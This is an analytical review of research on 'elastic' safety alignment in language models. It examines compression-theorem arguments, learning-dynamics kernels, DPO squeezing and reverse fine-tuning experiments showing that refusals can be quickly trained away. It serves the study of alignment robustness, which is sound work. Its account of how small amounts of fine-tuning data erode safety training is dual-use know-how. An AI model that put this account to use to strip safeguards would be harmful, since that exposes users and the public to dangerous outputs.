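The same thing can happen even when the signs match the theorem. Suppose half of the pretraining items were film reviews, and the rest were harmful answers and refusals in the old proportions. One more review would raise the alignment code length by 0.00099 nats and lower the pretraining code length by 0.0000094, close to the predicted ratio of −100, but the odds between harmful answers and refusals would not change. The fit to the alignment data can therefore worsen without a rebound, and the theorem does not distinguish this case from one in which harmful answers do rebound.

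### The signs in the proof

Ji and colleagues assume in their proof that the new data are independent of both the pretraining and the alignment data. Under that assumption, the signs are reversed, so adding new data improves the fit to the alignment data and worsens the fit to the pretraining data.

This happens because a pool made almost entirely of pretraining text closely follows the pretraining distribution. Texts that are rare in pretraining are rare in the pool, including some that are common in the alignment data. New data that are independent of pretraining put relatively more weight on those rare texts, which makes the pool's distribution flatter. The pool then fits the pretraining data somewhat worse, but it better fits any dataset whose common texts differ from those of pretraining.

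An example with four texts shows this. Suppose A and B each make up 37.5% of the pretraining data, and C and D each make up 12.5%. In the alignment data, A and C each make up 37.5%, and B and D each make up 12.5%, so a text's share of one dataset doesn't help predict its share of the other. Averaged over the possibilities, each text makes up 25% of independent new data. With 1,000 pretraining items and 10 alignment items, adding one such new item shortens the alignment code by 0.00032 nats and lengthens the pretraining code by 0.0000033 nats. The ratio of the two changes is still close to −100, but both changes have the opposite sign from those in the theorem.

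The proof goes wrong at an approximation. One step averages an expression containing 1/(k·x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the weights of a text in D1 and D2. Since k is huge, Ji and colleagues drop x₂ and use 1/(k·x₁). This is usually harmless, but here the final answer is the difference between 1/k and 1/(k+1), which is about 1/k². The dropped part is also of order 1/k² and slightly larger than the part they keep, so leaving it out changes the sign of the answer.

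With the average weight set to 1, as in the paper, the two results for the pretraining data are:

- as stated in the proof: −1/(k(k+1))
- with the dropped term restored: about +1/((α² − 1)·k²)

Here α is the Pareto parameter that controls how quickly large weights become rare. It must be greater than 1 for the average weight to exist, so the corrected value is always positive. Multiplying that value by −k gives the change for the alignment data, which is therefore negative. The reversal doesn't depend on the Pareto form. It happens whenever k exceeds 1 and the three datasets have independent weights drawn from the same distribution, unless all the weights are equal, in which case nothing changes.

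An earlier version of the paper had a different problem with signs. It defined the normalized rate as log M minus the compression rate, so a larger value meant better compression, but it still described smaller values as better. Its theorem stated that both rates rise. By the formula, new data would then improve the fit to D1 and D2 at once, which is impossible because the pool already minimises their total code length. The verbal description would instead mean that both fits worsen. To first order, this can happen only when the new data include texts that neither dataset contains, as in the film review example. The Pareto assumption rules this out because it gives every text some weight in every dataset.

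The later version fixes the inverted definition and gets the correct ratio of −k. But it keeps the approximation that produced the wrong sign for D1, and takes the sign for D2 from that.

Another restatement of the theorem instead changes the assumptions by splitting the pretraining data into three equal parts, with the alignment data distributed like one part and the new data like another. The new data now overlap with the pretraining data but have no particular similarity to the alignment data. For large k, these assumptions do produce the stated signs, so the theorem can be repaired.

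Under the repaired theorem, the fit to the alignment data worsens if the later data look more like pretraining data than like alignment data. Harmful fine-tuning data presumably meet that condition, but even without the theorem, we would expect training on harmful answers to make refusals less likely. The more surprising part of the elasticity claim is that models return to their pretraining distribution whatever the new data contain, and the pooled model does not support that.

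### Why pooling does not describe an aligned model

The proof would have a more basic problem even if all its signs were right. In the example, the pretraining data alone give a refusal rate of 10%, and adding the 10 alignment items raises it only to 10.8%. Reaching 80% would take 7,000 alignment items, seven times the number of pretraining items.

Real models don't behave this way. The aligned models that Tian and colleagues studied opened most replies to harmful requests with a refusal, even though alignment data are a tiny fraction of such models' training data. The versions of TinyLlama that Ji and colleagues used had been trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and the largest alignment set in their experiments had 10,000 examples. If those examples averaged 100 tokens, k would be 3 million. With the proportions in the example above, pooling would then raise the refusal rate by less than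 a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, leaving essentially no alignment for further fine-tuning to remove.

Safety training works because it comes last. Apart from any penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, its loss covers only the alignment data, not the pretraining data. Relatively few examples can therefore move the model a long way from its pretraining distribution, which greatly changes the ratio in the theorem.

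With only two kinds of answer, the ratio is easy to work out for any model, pooled or not. Let q be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. As before, harmful answers make up 10% of the alignment data and 90% of the pretraining data. For a small shift in q, the change in alignment code length divided by the change in pretraining code length is (q − 0.1)/(q − 0.9).

| Probability of a harmful answer | Alignment change divided by pretraining change |
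|---|---|
| 0.892 (the pooled model) | −100 |
| 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0 |

Dataset sizes don't appear in this formula. The value is −100 only because the pooled model is 100 times closer to the pretraining proportions than to the alignment proportions. A model that refuses 80% of the time is closer to the alignment proportions, so a small step toward harmful answers improves its fit to the pretraining data seven times as much as it worsens its fit to the alignment data. If the model matches its alignment data exactly, a small step has no first-order effect on the alignment fit.

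Alignment may still be easy to undo. A model's refusal rate could fall from 80% to 10% within a few dozen training steps, and behavioural studies do find large drops after fine-tuning on small amounts of data. But that speed would have to come from how training steps change probabilities in a neural network, which the pooled model leaves out.

The gap also appears in the paper's definition of elasticity. Ji and colleagues define a model as elastic if some simple operation, using a dataset much smaller than the alignment dataset, can bring it back to within a fixed distance of where it started. The theorem covers only the first tiny change, so it can't establish such a return. In the worked example, getting back to exactly 10% refusals would take 80 harmful items, eight times the size of the alignment dataset.

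One could object that the definition requires only a return to within some distance, a condition that is trivially true in the example. The pooled model is only about 0.0003 nats of KL divergence from the pretraining distribution, far below the threshold of 0.01 that Ji and colleagues use for a return in one of their experiments, so it would count as having reverted before any reverse fine-tuning.

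### What the theory implies about more data

Ji and colleagues report that models with more pretraining data lose safe behaviour faster under reverse fine-tuning, and describe this as consistent with the theorem. k does grow with the amount of pretraining data, but it is a ratio, so it can grow because its denominator shrinks.

With 10,000 pretraining items in the example instead of 1,000, one added harmful answer raises the alignment code length by 0.000089 nats, about a tenth of the earlier figure. The change in the pretraining code length falls by a factor of about 100, so the ratio of the alignment change to the pretraining change becomes ten times as large, even though the alignment change itself is smaller. In the theorem's own formulas, too, the alignment change shrinks in proportion to 1/k and the pretraining change in proportion to 1/k². Taken at face value, the theory predicts that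 a model with more pretraining loses less alignment per added item.

In the theorem, a larger alignment dataset makes k smaller and so reduces the imbalance. This is similarly hard to reconcile with the best-known part of the elasticity claim, that a more thoroughly aligned model returns faster. If the example had 100 alignment items instead of 10, an added harmful answer would raise their average code length by 0.00080 nats instead of 0.00088, so the model would lose its alignment slightly more slowly. Ji and colleagues seem to rely on this result when they suggest, as a remedy, keeping the datasets for different alignment goals similar in size so that later training doesn't erode what the model learned from the smaller ones.

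The experiments and the theorem therefore need to be assessed separately. A faster drop after more safety training may be a real effect, but the theorem doesn't predict it, so observing it would not confirm the theorem.

### Stated limitations and later use

Ji and colleagues list the Pareto assumption as their first limitation and call for empirical work on how the weights are really distributed. This is probably the least of the theorem's problems, since the derivation above shows that the ratio doesn't need the assumption. They also say that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment. In an appendix, they acknowledge that the weights within a dataset can't be fully independent, since they must add up to one, but argue that this hardly matters when there are very many texts.

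Ji and colleagues note in the appendices that real datasets often have mixed features, which makes it difficult to say when two of them meet the theorem's requirement of being independent and differently distributed. They present this as an obstacle to using the theorem to choose data quantities, but it is also a problem for the theorem itself, because the overlap between datasets determines which fit improves and which worsens. Pretraining text contains plenty of polite refusals and safety advice, and a benign instruction dataset may resemble the alignment data more than it resembles the average web page.

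There appears to be no published reply to the proof, and later papers have mostly adopted the theory as background. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use the spring formula as theoretical grounding and infer from it that the pretraining distribution pulls on a model with a force orders of magnitude stronger than the alignment data do. The analogy doesn't support that inference, because springs joined end to end all carry the same force, and the larger dataset differs only in moving less.

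Their measurements are more informative than the inference. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. They chose the examples at random, by largest gradient (those that would change the model's weights most), or by gradient nearest the median. Then they measured the KL divergence from each resulting model to the pretrained and the aligned versions, so they compared probability distributions rather than judged behaviour.

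| Model and examples | Divergence, pretrained | Divergence, aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama, random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama, near median | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen, near median | 0.18 | 0.17 |

In both models, the examples with the largest gradients left the model closest to its pretrained version and furthest from its aligned one. Bach and colleagues reasonably call this consistent with elastic reversion. For a more direct sign, they checked whether the gradients pointed from the aligned weights back toward the pretrained ones. In some parts of the final layer, large gradients pointed that way slightly more than median ones did, but in the middle layers there was no difference.

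These experiments don't test the theorem, because the researchers didn't vary the size of the pretraining or alignment data. All three selections contained the same number of examples, so a law based only on dataset sizes would predict the same movement for each. But Llama's divergence from its aligned version was more than twice as large after training on the largest-gradient examples as after training on those near the median. The difference came from the content of the new data, which also matters in the pooled derivation. Bach and colleagues found that the large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, such as classification, where the aligned model would normally have written a longer answer.

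## How one training step changes the probability of other responses

The compression theorem does not cover training steps. A training step on one example changes weights that the network uses for every prompt, so it also changes the probabilities of responses that are not in the training data.

### The similarity kernel

For each possible next token, a language model computes a number called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work out how a small training step on one prompt changes the log-probabilities on another:

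change in log-probabilities ≈ −η · A · K · G

Here η is the learning rate. G is the error on the training example, the model's probabilities minus the target. In supervised fine-tuning, G pushes the trained token up by one minus its probability and every other token down by its own probability. K is the kernel, which measures how similarly the two prompts' logits respond to changes in the weights. When K is close to zero, training on one prompt has almost no effect on the other. A keeps the probabilities adding up to one.

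Ren and Sutherland illustrate the kernel with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Fours and nines look alike, so training on a four also makes the network more likely to classify a nine as a four.

They then fine-tuned language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred responses from datasets of preference pairs, and measured log-probabilities during training. The preferred responses became more probable throughout. The probability of the dispreferred responses to the same prompts, which were not in the training data, rose slightly at first and then fell. The probability of randomly shuffled words fell from the start.

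In the kernel account, training also raises the probability of ordinary English because it resembles the preferred responses closely enough. As the model fits its data, the error shrinks and this effect weakens, while the growing probability of the trained responses leaves less for all others. The researchers measured the likelihoods of fixed texts, but they did not select them for harmfulness.

### One prompt with three replies

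Training on one reply can raise the probability of another even when their kernel similarity is zero. Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies: a refusal with probability 0.90, a harmful answer with probability 0.01, and a harmless, helpful answer with probability 0.09. Suppose also that each reply is a single token and the kernel K is the identity matrix, so the error on one reply changes only that reply's logit.

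With a step size of 1, training on the helpful answer changes the three logits by −0.90, −0.01 and +0.91. The harmful answer's new probability is

0.01·e^(−0.01) / (0.90·e^(−0.90) + 0.01·e^(−0.01) + 0.09·e^(0.91)) ≈ 0.0165

The harmful answer's logit fell slightly, but the refusal's fell much further. The refusal's probability dropped by 0.29, and a little of that went to the harmful answer.

| Steps on the helpful answer | Refusal | Harmful | Helpful |
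|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.0100 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.0165 | 0.373 |
| 2 | 0.317 | 0.0155 | 0.668 |
| 5 | 0.109 | 0.0099 | 0.881 |

The gain is temporary, because the helpful answer eventually takes probability from both other responses. But the harmful answer keeps becoming more likely relative to the refusal. The refusal is 90 times as likely as the harmful answer at the start, 37 times after one step and 11 times after five.

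With this kernel, a small training step makes an untrained reply more probable when the sum of the squared probabilities of all replies is larger than the probabilities of the untrained and trained replies added together. In the example, the sum of squares is 0.82 and the two probabilities add up to 0.10. The condition holds when one reply dominates and the trained and untrained replies are both rare, as happens after safety training on prompts the model refuses.

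### When the effect reaches other prompts

The example can be extended with a second prompt, a dangerous request that the model refuses with probability 0.99 and answers harmfully with probability 0.01. We assume that its kernel with the first prompt is half the identity matrix, so its logits move half as far as the first prompt's. Five training steps on the first prompt raise the probability of the harmful answer to the second from 0.010 to 0.028. Here the gain lasts because there is no helpful answer to absorb the probability that the refusal loses.

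This route requires the model to be fairly likely to refuse the training prompt. If it refuses an ordinary cooking question with probability 0.001, each training step on that question lowers the refusal's logit by at most 0.001 on the question itself and 0.0005 on the dangerous request. A thousand steps would lower the logit on the dangerous request by at most 0.5. Under this simple kernel, training on harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse should weaken its refusals far more than training on prompts it already answers.

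Real kernels also link different replies. A helpful answer and a harmful one may both begin with "Sure", so training on the helpful answer can raise the probability of agreeing to a dangerous request even if the model never refuses the training prompt. Ren and Sutherland's measurements suggest that these links depend heavily on style. Two texts written by ChatGPT counted as similar even when their meanings differed widely. Training also made the answer to one training question more probable as a reply to unrelated training questions.

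Measuring these links for whole replies takes a lot of computation because the kernel has an entry for every pair of tokens at every pair of positions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies models that refuse harmless requests, applies the same formula to the influence of one prompt on another, but only for the first token of the reply. Even with that limit, it uses an approximation to fit the calculation into memory. A first-token kernel can show whether training on one prompt makes the reply to another less likely to open with a refusal, but not whether the rest of that reply becomes harmful.

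### The squeezing effect

DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. Lowering the rejected reply's probability can also make many other replies less probable, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. They prove that training a simple softmax classifier for one step against a class makes that class less probable and the most probable of the other classes more probable. If the probabilities are nearly equal, all the other classes gain, but if one class dominates, the rest tend to lose probability to it too. The effect is stronger when the class being trained against was already unlikely.

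In the three-reply example, one step away from the harmful answer changes the probabilities as follows:

| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.900 | 0.956 |
| Harmful | 0.0100 | 0.0016 |
| Helpful | 0.090 | 0.043 |

The helpful answer loses more than half its probability, even though the training step did not target it. About 85% of the probability that the refusal gains comes from the helpful answer, and only 15% comes from the harmful answer.

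*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces Ren and Sutherland's classifier tests and also attributes the effect to softmax normalization. In language models, Ren and Sutherland found that the log-probabilities of nearly all the responses they tracked fell during DPO, including the preferred ones. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each preferred response. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 nats within eight passes through the data. For comparison, the preferred response's own log-probability rose from −130 to −90 during supervised fine-tuning.

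They also tried to weaken the effect by training on both preferred and rejected responses in the supervised stage before DPO. The rejected responses were then no longer improbable when DPO began, and the probability of other responses fell more slowly, as the account predicts. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's replies to the standard model's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%. Both judged general quality, so these results don't show whether safety improved.

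The classifier proof covers only the downward push. When the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same context, part of the upward push cancels the pressure on all other tokens. If the kernel is also the identity, the preferred token must gain probability. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts differ, as they usually do after the first few words of the two replies. Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), adds that DPO has to be tracked over many steps, because the rejected reply keeps getting less probable and this strengthens the squeeze.

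But the preferred token can lose probability even in an identical context. Razin and colleagues used DPO on a single prompt to train OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". On average over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. An identity kernel can't produce this result. Razin and colleagues attribute it to the vectors that the model uses to turn its internal state into logits. DPO trains the model along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Because these vectors are similar, their difference may contain little of what they share. Any word whose vector points along that difference can gain probability, including one with the opposite meaning. Squeezing therefore doesn't fully explain where the probability goes.

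Squeezing may partly explain why a harmful reply is improbable after DPO, because it makes nearly every reply except the model's most probable one improbable. Later training that spreads the probability out again would then make harmful and harmless text more probable together. This would fit Giordani's finding that harmless texts lost and regained likelihood in much the same way as harmful ones, although nobody has shown that squeezing caused the loss in that model.

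In the toy model, one step on the helpful answer from the squeezed probabilities raises the harmful answer's probability from 0.0016 to 0.0033, a gain of 0.73 nats, compared with 0.50 from the original starting point. The more suppressed answer recovers faster in nats per step but remains much less probable. The calculation doesn't use a pretraining distribution.

### The rebound and driving forces

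In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang and colleagues use the kernel account to predict behaviour. Theorem 2.9 in their paper gives the change in the alignment score S, the total probability of aligned replies, during one step of supervised fine-tuning. For one prompt, one-token replies and an identity kernel, it reduces to

change in S ≈ η · S · (1 − S) · (driving force + rebound force)

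driving force = Σ d(x) · [a(x) − m(x)]

rebound force = −S · Σ a(x)² + (1 − S) · Σ m(x)²

Here d(x) is reply x's share of the training data, a(x) is its share of the model's aligned replies, and m(x) is its share of the misaligned ones. The driving force is positive when the data resemble the model's aligned replies more than its misaligned ones. The rebound force depends on how the model currently divides probability among replies.

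In the three-reply example, the refusal and the helpful answer are both aligned, so S is 0.99. Training on the helpful answer gives a driving force of +0.09 and a rebound force of −0.82. Multiplying their sum by S(1 − S) = 0.0099 gives a predicted fall in S of 0.0072. The exact fall is 0.0065, even though the training data are entirely aligned. The two figures differ because a step size of 1 is too large for the approximation to be precise.

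The sums of squares measure how concentrated probability is within each group of replies. Each sum is 1 if the group contains a single reply and 1/n if it contains n equally likely replies. Suppose ten differently worded refusals, each with probability 0.09, replace the single refusal. S is still 0.99, but the rebound force shrinks from −0.82 to −0.08. The same training step then lowers the harmful answer's probability from 0.0100 to 0.0094 instead of raising it to 0.0165.

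This protection depends on the model treating the ten refusals as different. If the kernel links them so closely that a change to one changes them all equally, the harmful answer's probability rises to 0.0165 again. Many rewordings of one refusal may therefore protect less than the same number of distinct refusals. The full theorem accounts for links between responses by weighting the sums of squares with K.

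The theorem has no term for the pretraining distribution, so pretraining influences the result only through the model's current probabilities and kernel. If the aligned and misaligned replies are equally narrow, the simplified rebound force is zero at S = 0.5, whatever the base model's score was. If the base model scored 0.99 and the current score is 0.90, this force would lower S, moving it further from the base model's score.

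The theorem applies equally to misaligned models. If the harmful answer has probability 0.90 and the refusal 0.01, training on the third reply raises the refusal's probability to 0.0165. Huang and colleagues therefore tested reversing both aligned and misaligned training. The elasticity claim also allows a model to move back toward safe behaviour if its base model was safer, but unlike this theorem, it makes the direction of the return depend on pretraining.

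Calling the rebound term a "force" can be misleading, because it doesn't act on its own. The rebound force and the driving force are two parts of a single quantity, the difference between the data and the model's current predictions. If the training data have exactly the same distribution as the model's replies, the two forces cancel and the expected change is zero. In this simplified setting, repeated small steps move the model toward the distribution of the new data.

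Changing the training prompts can change the rebound, because the general formula for the rebound force includes the model's predictions on those prompts. Huang and colleagues describe the rebound as intrinsic to the model and write that the training distribution enters only the driving force, but this is true only of the target replies. When the model is trained on a harmless question that it almost never refuses, there is little refusal probability to push down, so the force on dangerous requests could be weak.

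### Changes near 0 and 1

The factor S(1 − S) is largest at S = 0.5 and approaches zero as S nears 0 or 1. With a total force of −1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers S by 2.5 percentage points at S = 0.5, by 0.9 points at S = 0.9, and by only 0.01 points at S = 0.999. A highly aligned model can therefore look stable in behavioural tests while training is steadily undoing its alignment.

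The factor disappears if the score is converted to log-odds, log(S/(1 − S)). A small change in S changes the log-odds by that amount divided by S(1 − S), so the rule becomes

change in log-odds ≈ η · (driving force + rebound force)

In the example just given, the log-odds fall by 0.1 per step at every starting score. The safety score S therefore takes about 47 steps to fall from 0.999 to 0.90, and then about 44 to fall from 0.90 to 0.10. A plot of S would show a long plateau followed by a steep drop, even though the log-odds fall at a constant rate.

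The theorem's prediction about stronger alignment also depends on whether change is measured in log-odds or in probability. With one aligned and one misaligned reply, the rebound force is −0.80 at S = 0.90 and −0.998 at S = 0.999. The more aligned model therefore has a slightly stronger rebound in log-odds, but that rebound contributes about 70 times less to the first step's drop in S. Further safety training could strengthen the rebound by more than this if it narrows the range of aligned replies. Otherwise, the theorem gives little reason to expect a more aligned model's safety rate to start falling faster.

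For a whole test set, the conversion to log-odds is only approximate, because each prompt has its own factor S(1 − S). Suppose a model always behaves safely on nine of ten prompts and never on the tenth. Its average score is 0.90, which would give a factor of 0.09. But the factor for each prompt is zero, so to first order the score can't change.

For longer replies, the theorem applies a similar uncertainty factor at each token, based on the chance that the reply will turn out aligned given the words so far. On average, this factor can only shrink as the reply continues, because each new token may help settle whether the reply will be safe. This explains why the first few tokens matter so much better than the explanation from Huang and colleagues, who connect it to short openings being more probable than long ones. The theorem adds up all openings of a given length, so their probabilities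 total one whether the openings are short or long.

### Whether the kernel stays stable

The formula for a single step uses the kernel only at that step. To predict a whole fine-tuning run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable, which is weaker than assuming that the kernel never changes. Huang and colleagues make the same assumption, but restrict their theory to supervised fine-tuning on limited data and say that the kernel description does not cover pretraining.

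Ren and Sutherland checked the assumption directly in the digit network, where the ranking of influences between digits became stable after the early part of training. Calculating the full kernel of a language model required too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound calculated from observed changes in log-probability. The bound was fairly stable, but the kernel could have changed more than the bound did.

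Later measurements seem to conflict. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel of a fine-tuned language model changed in size but kept almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the initial kernel. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compared the kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training, using 256 samples. The kernel changed very little under reinforcement learning but much more under supervised fine-tuning, the case Huang and colleagues' theorem covers.

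The two studies used different measures, so their results may be compatible. If every entry of a kernel doubled, the cosine similarity between the old and new kernels would be 1, while the relative distance between them would be 100%. Doubling would make all the effects twice as fast without changing which replies become more likely relative to others. But changes that matter for safety can occur even when cosine similarity is high. If most of the kernel reflects what all fluent text has in common, the entries linking refusals to harmful answers could change substantially and barely affect the cosine similarity.

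Huang and colleagues did not measure the rebound and driving forces in their language models because they considered this intractable at that scale. They present their experiments as tests of whether safety scores move as the theory predicts. A fall in the score that fits the theory could therefore have other causes, and the size of the rebound force in a real chat model remains unknown.

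## Experiments that align a model and then train it in the opposite direction

Two groups have fine-tuned models toward one kind of behaviour and then toward its opposite, to see how easily the first change can be reversed. Ji and colleagues were looking for elasticity, while Huang and colleagues were testing predictions from their theory of training steps. In both sets of experiments, the second stage quickly reversed the first. Their results are harder to reconcile on whether a longer first stage makes the reversal faster.

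Both groups started from pretrained models and did the alignment themselves, so they knew what alignment data each model had seen. Most of their results are scores for sampled replies, but Ji and colleagues also report some training losses, and Huang and colleagues report some log-probabilities.

### Training one copy of a model on another copy's answers

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution, and rebound, an aligned model's tendency to return to that distribution. To test for resistance, they fine-tuned a pretrained model for one pass over a dataset and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then had each copy answer a set of held-out prompts and used its answers to train the other copies.

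Training copy 1 on answers from copy 2, which has been fine-tuned further, continues the original fine-tuning. Training copy 2 on copy 1's answers moves it back toward the pretrained model. If models resist alignment, this backward training should be easier, with a lower training loss.

The researchers did this with Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets: Alpaca, TruthfulQA and the safe part of BeaverTails, a collection of questions with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons. These are the losses for Llama2-7B:

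| Copies compared | Alpaca, backward | Alpaca, forward | BeaverTails, backward | BeaverTails, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.1589 | 0.2018 | 0.2730 | 0.2809 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1953 | 0.2143 | 0.2654 | 0.2691 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.1666 | 0.2346 | 0.2845 | 0.2883 |

Averaged over the three models and three pairs of copies, the gap is smallest on the safety dataset, BeaverTails, at 0.014, compared with 0.025 on TruthfulQA and 0.039 on Alpaca. The smallest of the 27 individual gaps is 0.0002, and the table gives only one loss per run, with no measure of how much it would vary between repeated runs.

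A bigger problem is that the two runs in each comparison have different targets. The average loss on a set of answers has two parts:

loss = unpredictability of the answers + divergence of the model from whatever produced them

Suppose copy 1's answers have an unpredictability of 0.15 per token, perhaps because they are short or repetitive, and copy 2's have 0.20. Suppose also that each copy diverges from the other by 0.01. The backward loss is then 0.16 and the forward loss 0.21, a gap as large as many of those on Alpaca, even though both copies are equally far from their targets. As training goes on, the divergence shrinks and the loss depends even more on the unpredictability of the target answers.

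The published losses allow a fairer comparison because copy 1, going forward, and copy 3, going backward, both trained on copy 2's answers. The next table gives the forward loss minus the backward loss. Assuming that both runs used the same set of answers, the subtraction cancels out the answers' unpredictability. A positive number is evidence for resistance.

| Dataset | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
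|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.0065 | −0.0191 | 0.0305 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.0350 | 0.0286 | 0.0156 |
| BeaverTails | 0.0155 | 0.0119 | 0.0148 |

Going backward still has the lower loss in eight of nine cases, so predictability doesn't explain the whole result. But copy 2 may simply be more similar to copy 3 than to copy 1, because fine-tuning usually changes a model most at the beginning. Copy 2's answers would then be easy for copy 3 to learn even if copy 3 had no tendency to return toward its pretrained state.

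Another comparison of the same losses also fits this explanation. Copy 2 was the starting point for training in both directions, backward on copy 1's answers and forward on copy 3's. The backward run had the lower loss in only five of nine cases: all three on Alpaca, one of three on TruthfulQA and one of three on BeaverTails. For both Llama2 models, the backward loss on the safety data was slightly higher than the forward loss. The two runs again had different targets, so this comparison has the same weakness as the original one, but if models generally resisted alignment, the backward run should have had the lower loss more often.

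Using each copy's loss on its own answers as a baseline would settle much of this. That loss measures how unpredictable the answers are, so subtracting it from the other copy's training loss on them would leave the part that reflects how far that copy has to move. Including the pretrained model would also help, since none of the 27 comparisons uses it. The losses measure the likelihood only of ordinary or safe answers, so they don't show how likely harmful responses are.

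### Thousands of positive examples, then a few negative ones

For the rebound experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples. They then fine-tuned each model on 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 negative examples. In the safety version, the positive examples were safe answers from BeaverTails and the negative ones were unsafe answers. In the sentiment version, they were favourable and unfavourable film reviews, respectively, from the IMDb sentiment dataset.

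The researchers scored sampled text in both versions. For the reviews, they gave the model the first two to eight tokens of a review to continue and used a classifier to measure the share of continuations with positive sentiment. For safety, they scored each reply with a cost model, which is trained to rate how harmful a reply is, and averaged the scores.

Models with more positive training started with better scores and lost them faster when negative training began. The decline then slowed and levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast early drop to the model's distance from its pretrained distribution, and say the decline levelled off because the model had come close to that distribution. But the curves show scores, not distances. A model that has learned the negative data has little left to learn from more of it, so its score would level off however close it was to the pretrained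 distribution.

The faster drop could also come from the higher starting point. A model with further to fall loses more per step even if both models follow the same rule, as with the gaps of 20 and 40 nats in the earlier example.

Ji and colleagues also found that models with more positive training ended up with worse scores after negative training, so the curves cross. Their higher starting scores don't explain this crossing. A return to the pretrained distribution doesn't obviously explain it either, because two models approaching the same endpoint under the same rule would keep their order.

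The crossing may occur because models learn more than sentiment or safety from positive training. A model trained on 10,000 favourable reviews also learns how IMDb reviews are written, so it can then learn to write unfavourable ones by changing little besides the sentiment. A model that has seen only 1,000 reviews may still be learning the format as well as the sentiment. The same could apply to BeaverTails, whose safe and unsafe answers come from one collection. Researchers could test this by giving every model 10,000 reviews in the first stage and varying only the share that are favourable. If the crossing disappeared, familiarity with the format would be the likely cause.

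### Larger models and longer pretraining

Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models lost their positive scores faster at first and more slowly afterwards, on both the reviews and the safety data. The researchers conclude that rebound grows with model size.

Larger models also tend to learn more from a given number of examples, whatever the examples contain. A 7-billion-parameter model might therefore pick up negative behaviour quickly even without any earlier positive training. Fine-tuning each pretrained model directly on the negative data would show how fast it learns the behaviour without that training, and only speed beyond this baseline would be evidence for a rebound.

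The researchers varied the amount of pretraining by using versions of TinyLlama saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. On both tasks, the early decline was faster in versions with more pretraining. An appendix reports the same trend for versions saved after 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens, though only on film reviews. A model's general ability also improves with more pretraining over this range, so the objection about faster learning applies again. It probably applies most strongly between 0.1 and 1.0 trillion tokens, because the amount of training grows tenfold there.

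The appendix has three more checks:

- The researchers replaced supervised training with DPO in the negative stage, using negative texts as the preferred replies and positive texts as the rejected ones. The pattern persisted, and it again became stronger with model size and with pretraining.
- They reversed the order, training on negative reviews first and positive ones afterwards. The rebound appeared in this direction too, and larger models again showed more of it.
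- They ran the original order on Qwen1.5 72B and found the same effect in a model ten times larger than the others.

All three checks used film reviews. The evidence about safety therefore comes from the supervised experiments on BeaverTails, which used models of at most 7 billion parameters. On the project's web page, hosted by Peking University, the researchers say the effect also persists under reinforcement learning from human feedback and two other preference methods, KTO and SimPO.

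The reversed-order check rules out the explanation that harmful or negative text is inherently easier to learn. It does little to show whether models return to their pretrained distribution. A pretrained model writes both favourable and unfavourable reviews, so the second round of training starts by moving the model toward that mixture, whichever direction it goes. A pull from pretraining can be distinguished from ordinary learning only once the score reaches the pretrained level. Further change should become noticeably harder there if pretraining exerts a pull, whereas a model that is only learning the new data should not slow down.

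### The return to baseline

Huang and colleagues trained models in one direction and then in the opposite direction, tracking them step by step through both stages. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and the base version of Qwen3-8B, but left Qwen out of the safety tests because its released base version already behaves as if safety-trained. Before the first stage, they briefly trained every model on Alpaca so that it could follow instructions. The baseline is therefore a lightly instruction-tuned model, and a model that returns to it has not quite returned to its pretrained state.

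Each stage used 8,192 examples. In the safety experiment, the first stage trained the models on safe replies that Qwen3-8B wrote to BeaverTails prompts, and the second trained them on the unsafe replies from the original dataset. A judge model then classified the models' replies to 1,000 prompts. The researchers had first tried the safe replies included in BeaverTails, but the base models learned them poorly and reached quite different levels of safety.

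The safety rate fell rapidly to its baseline in the second stage, however long the first stage had lasted. Experiments with film reviews gave the same result in both directions. Huang and colleagues measured behaviour, averaged the results over three runs with different random seeds, and plotted them as curves without listing the numbers of steps.

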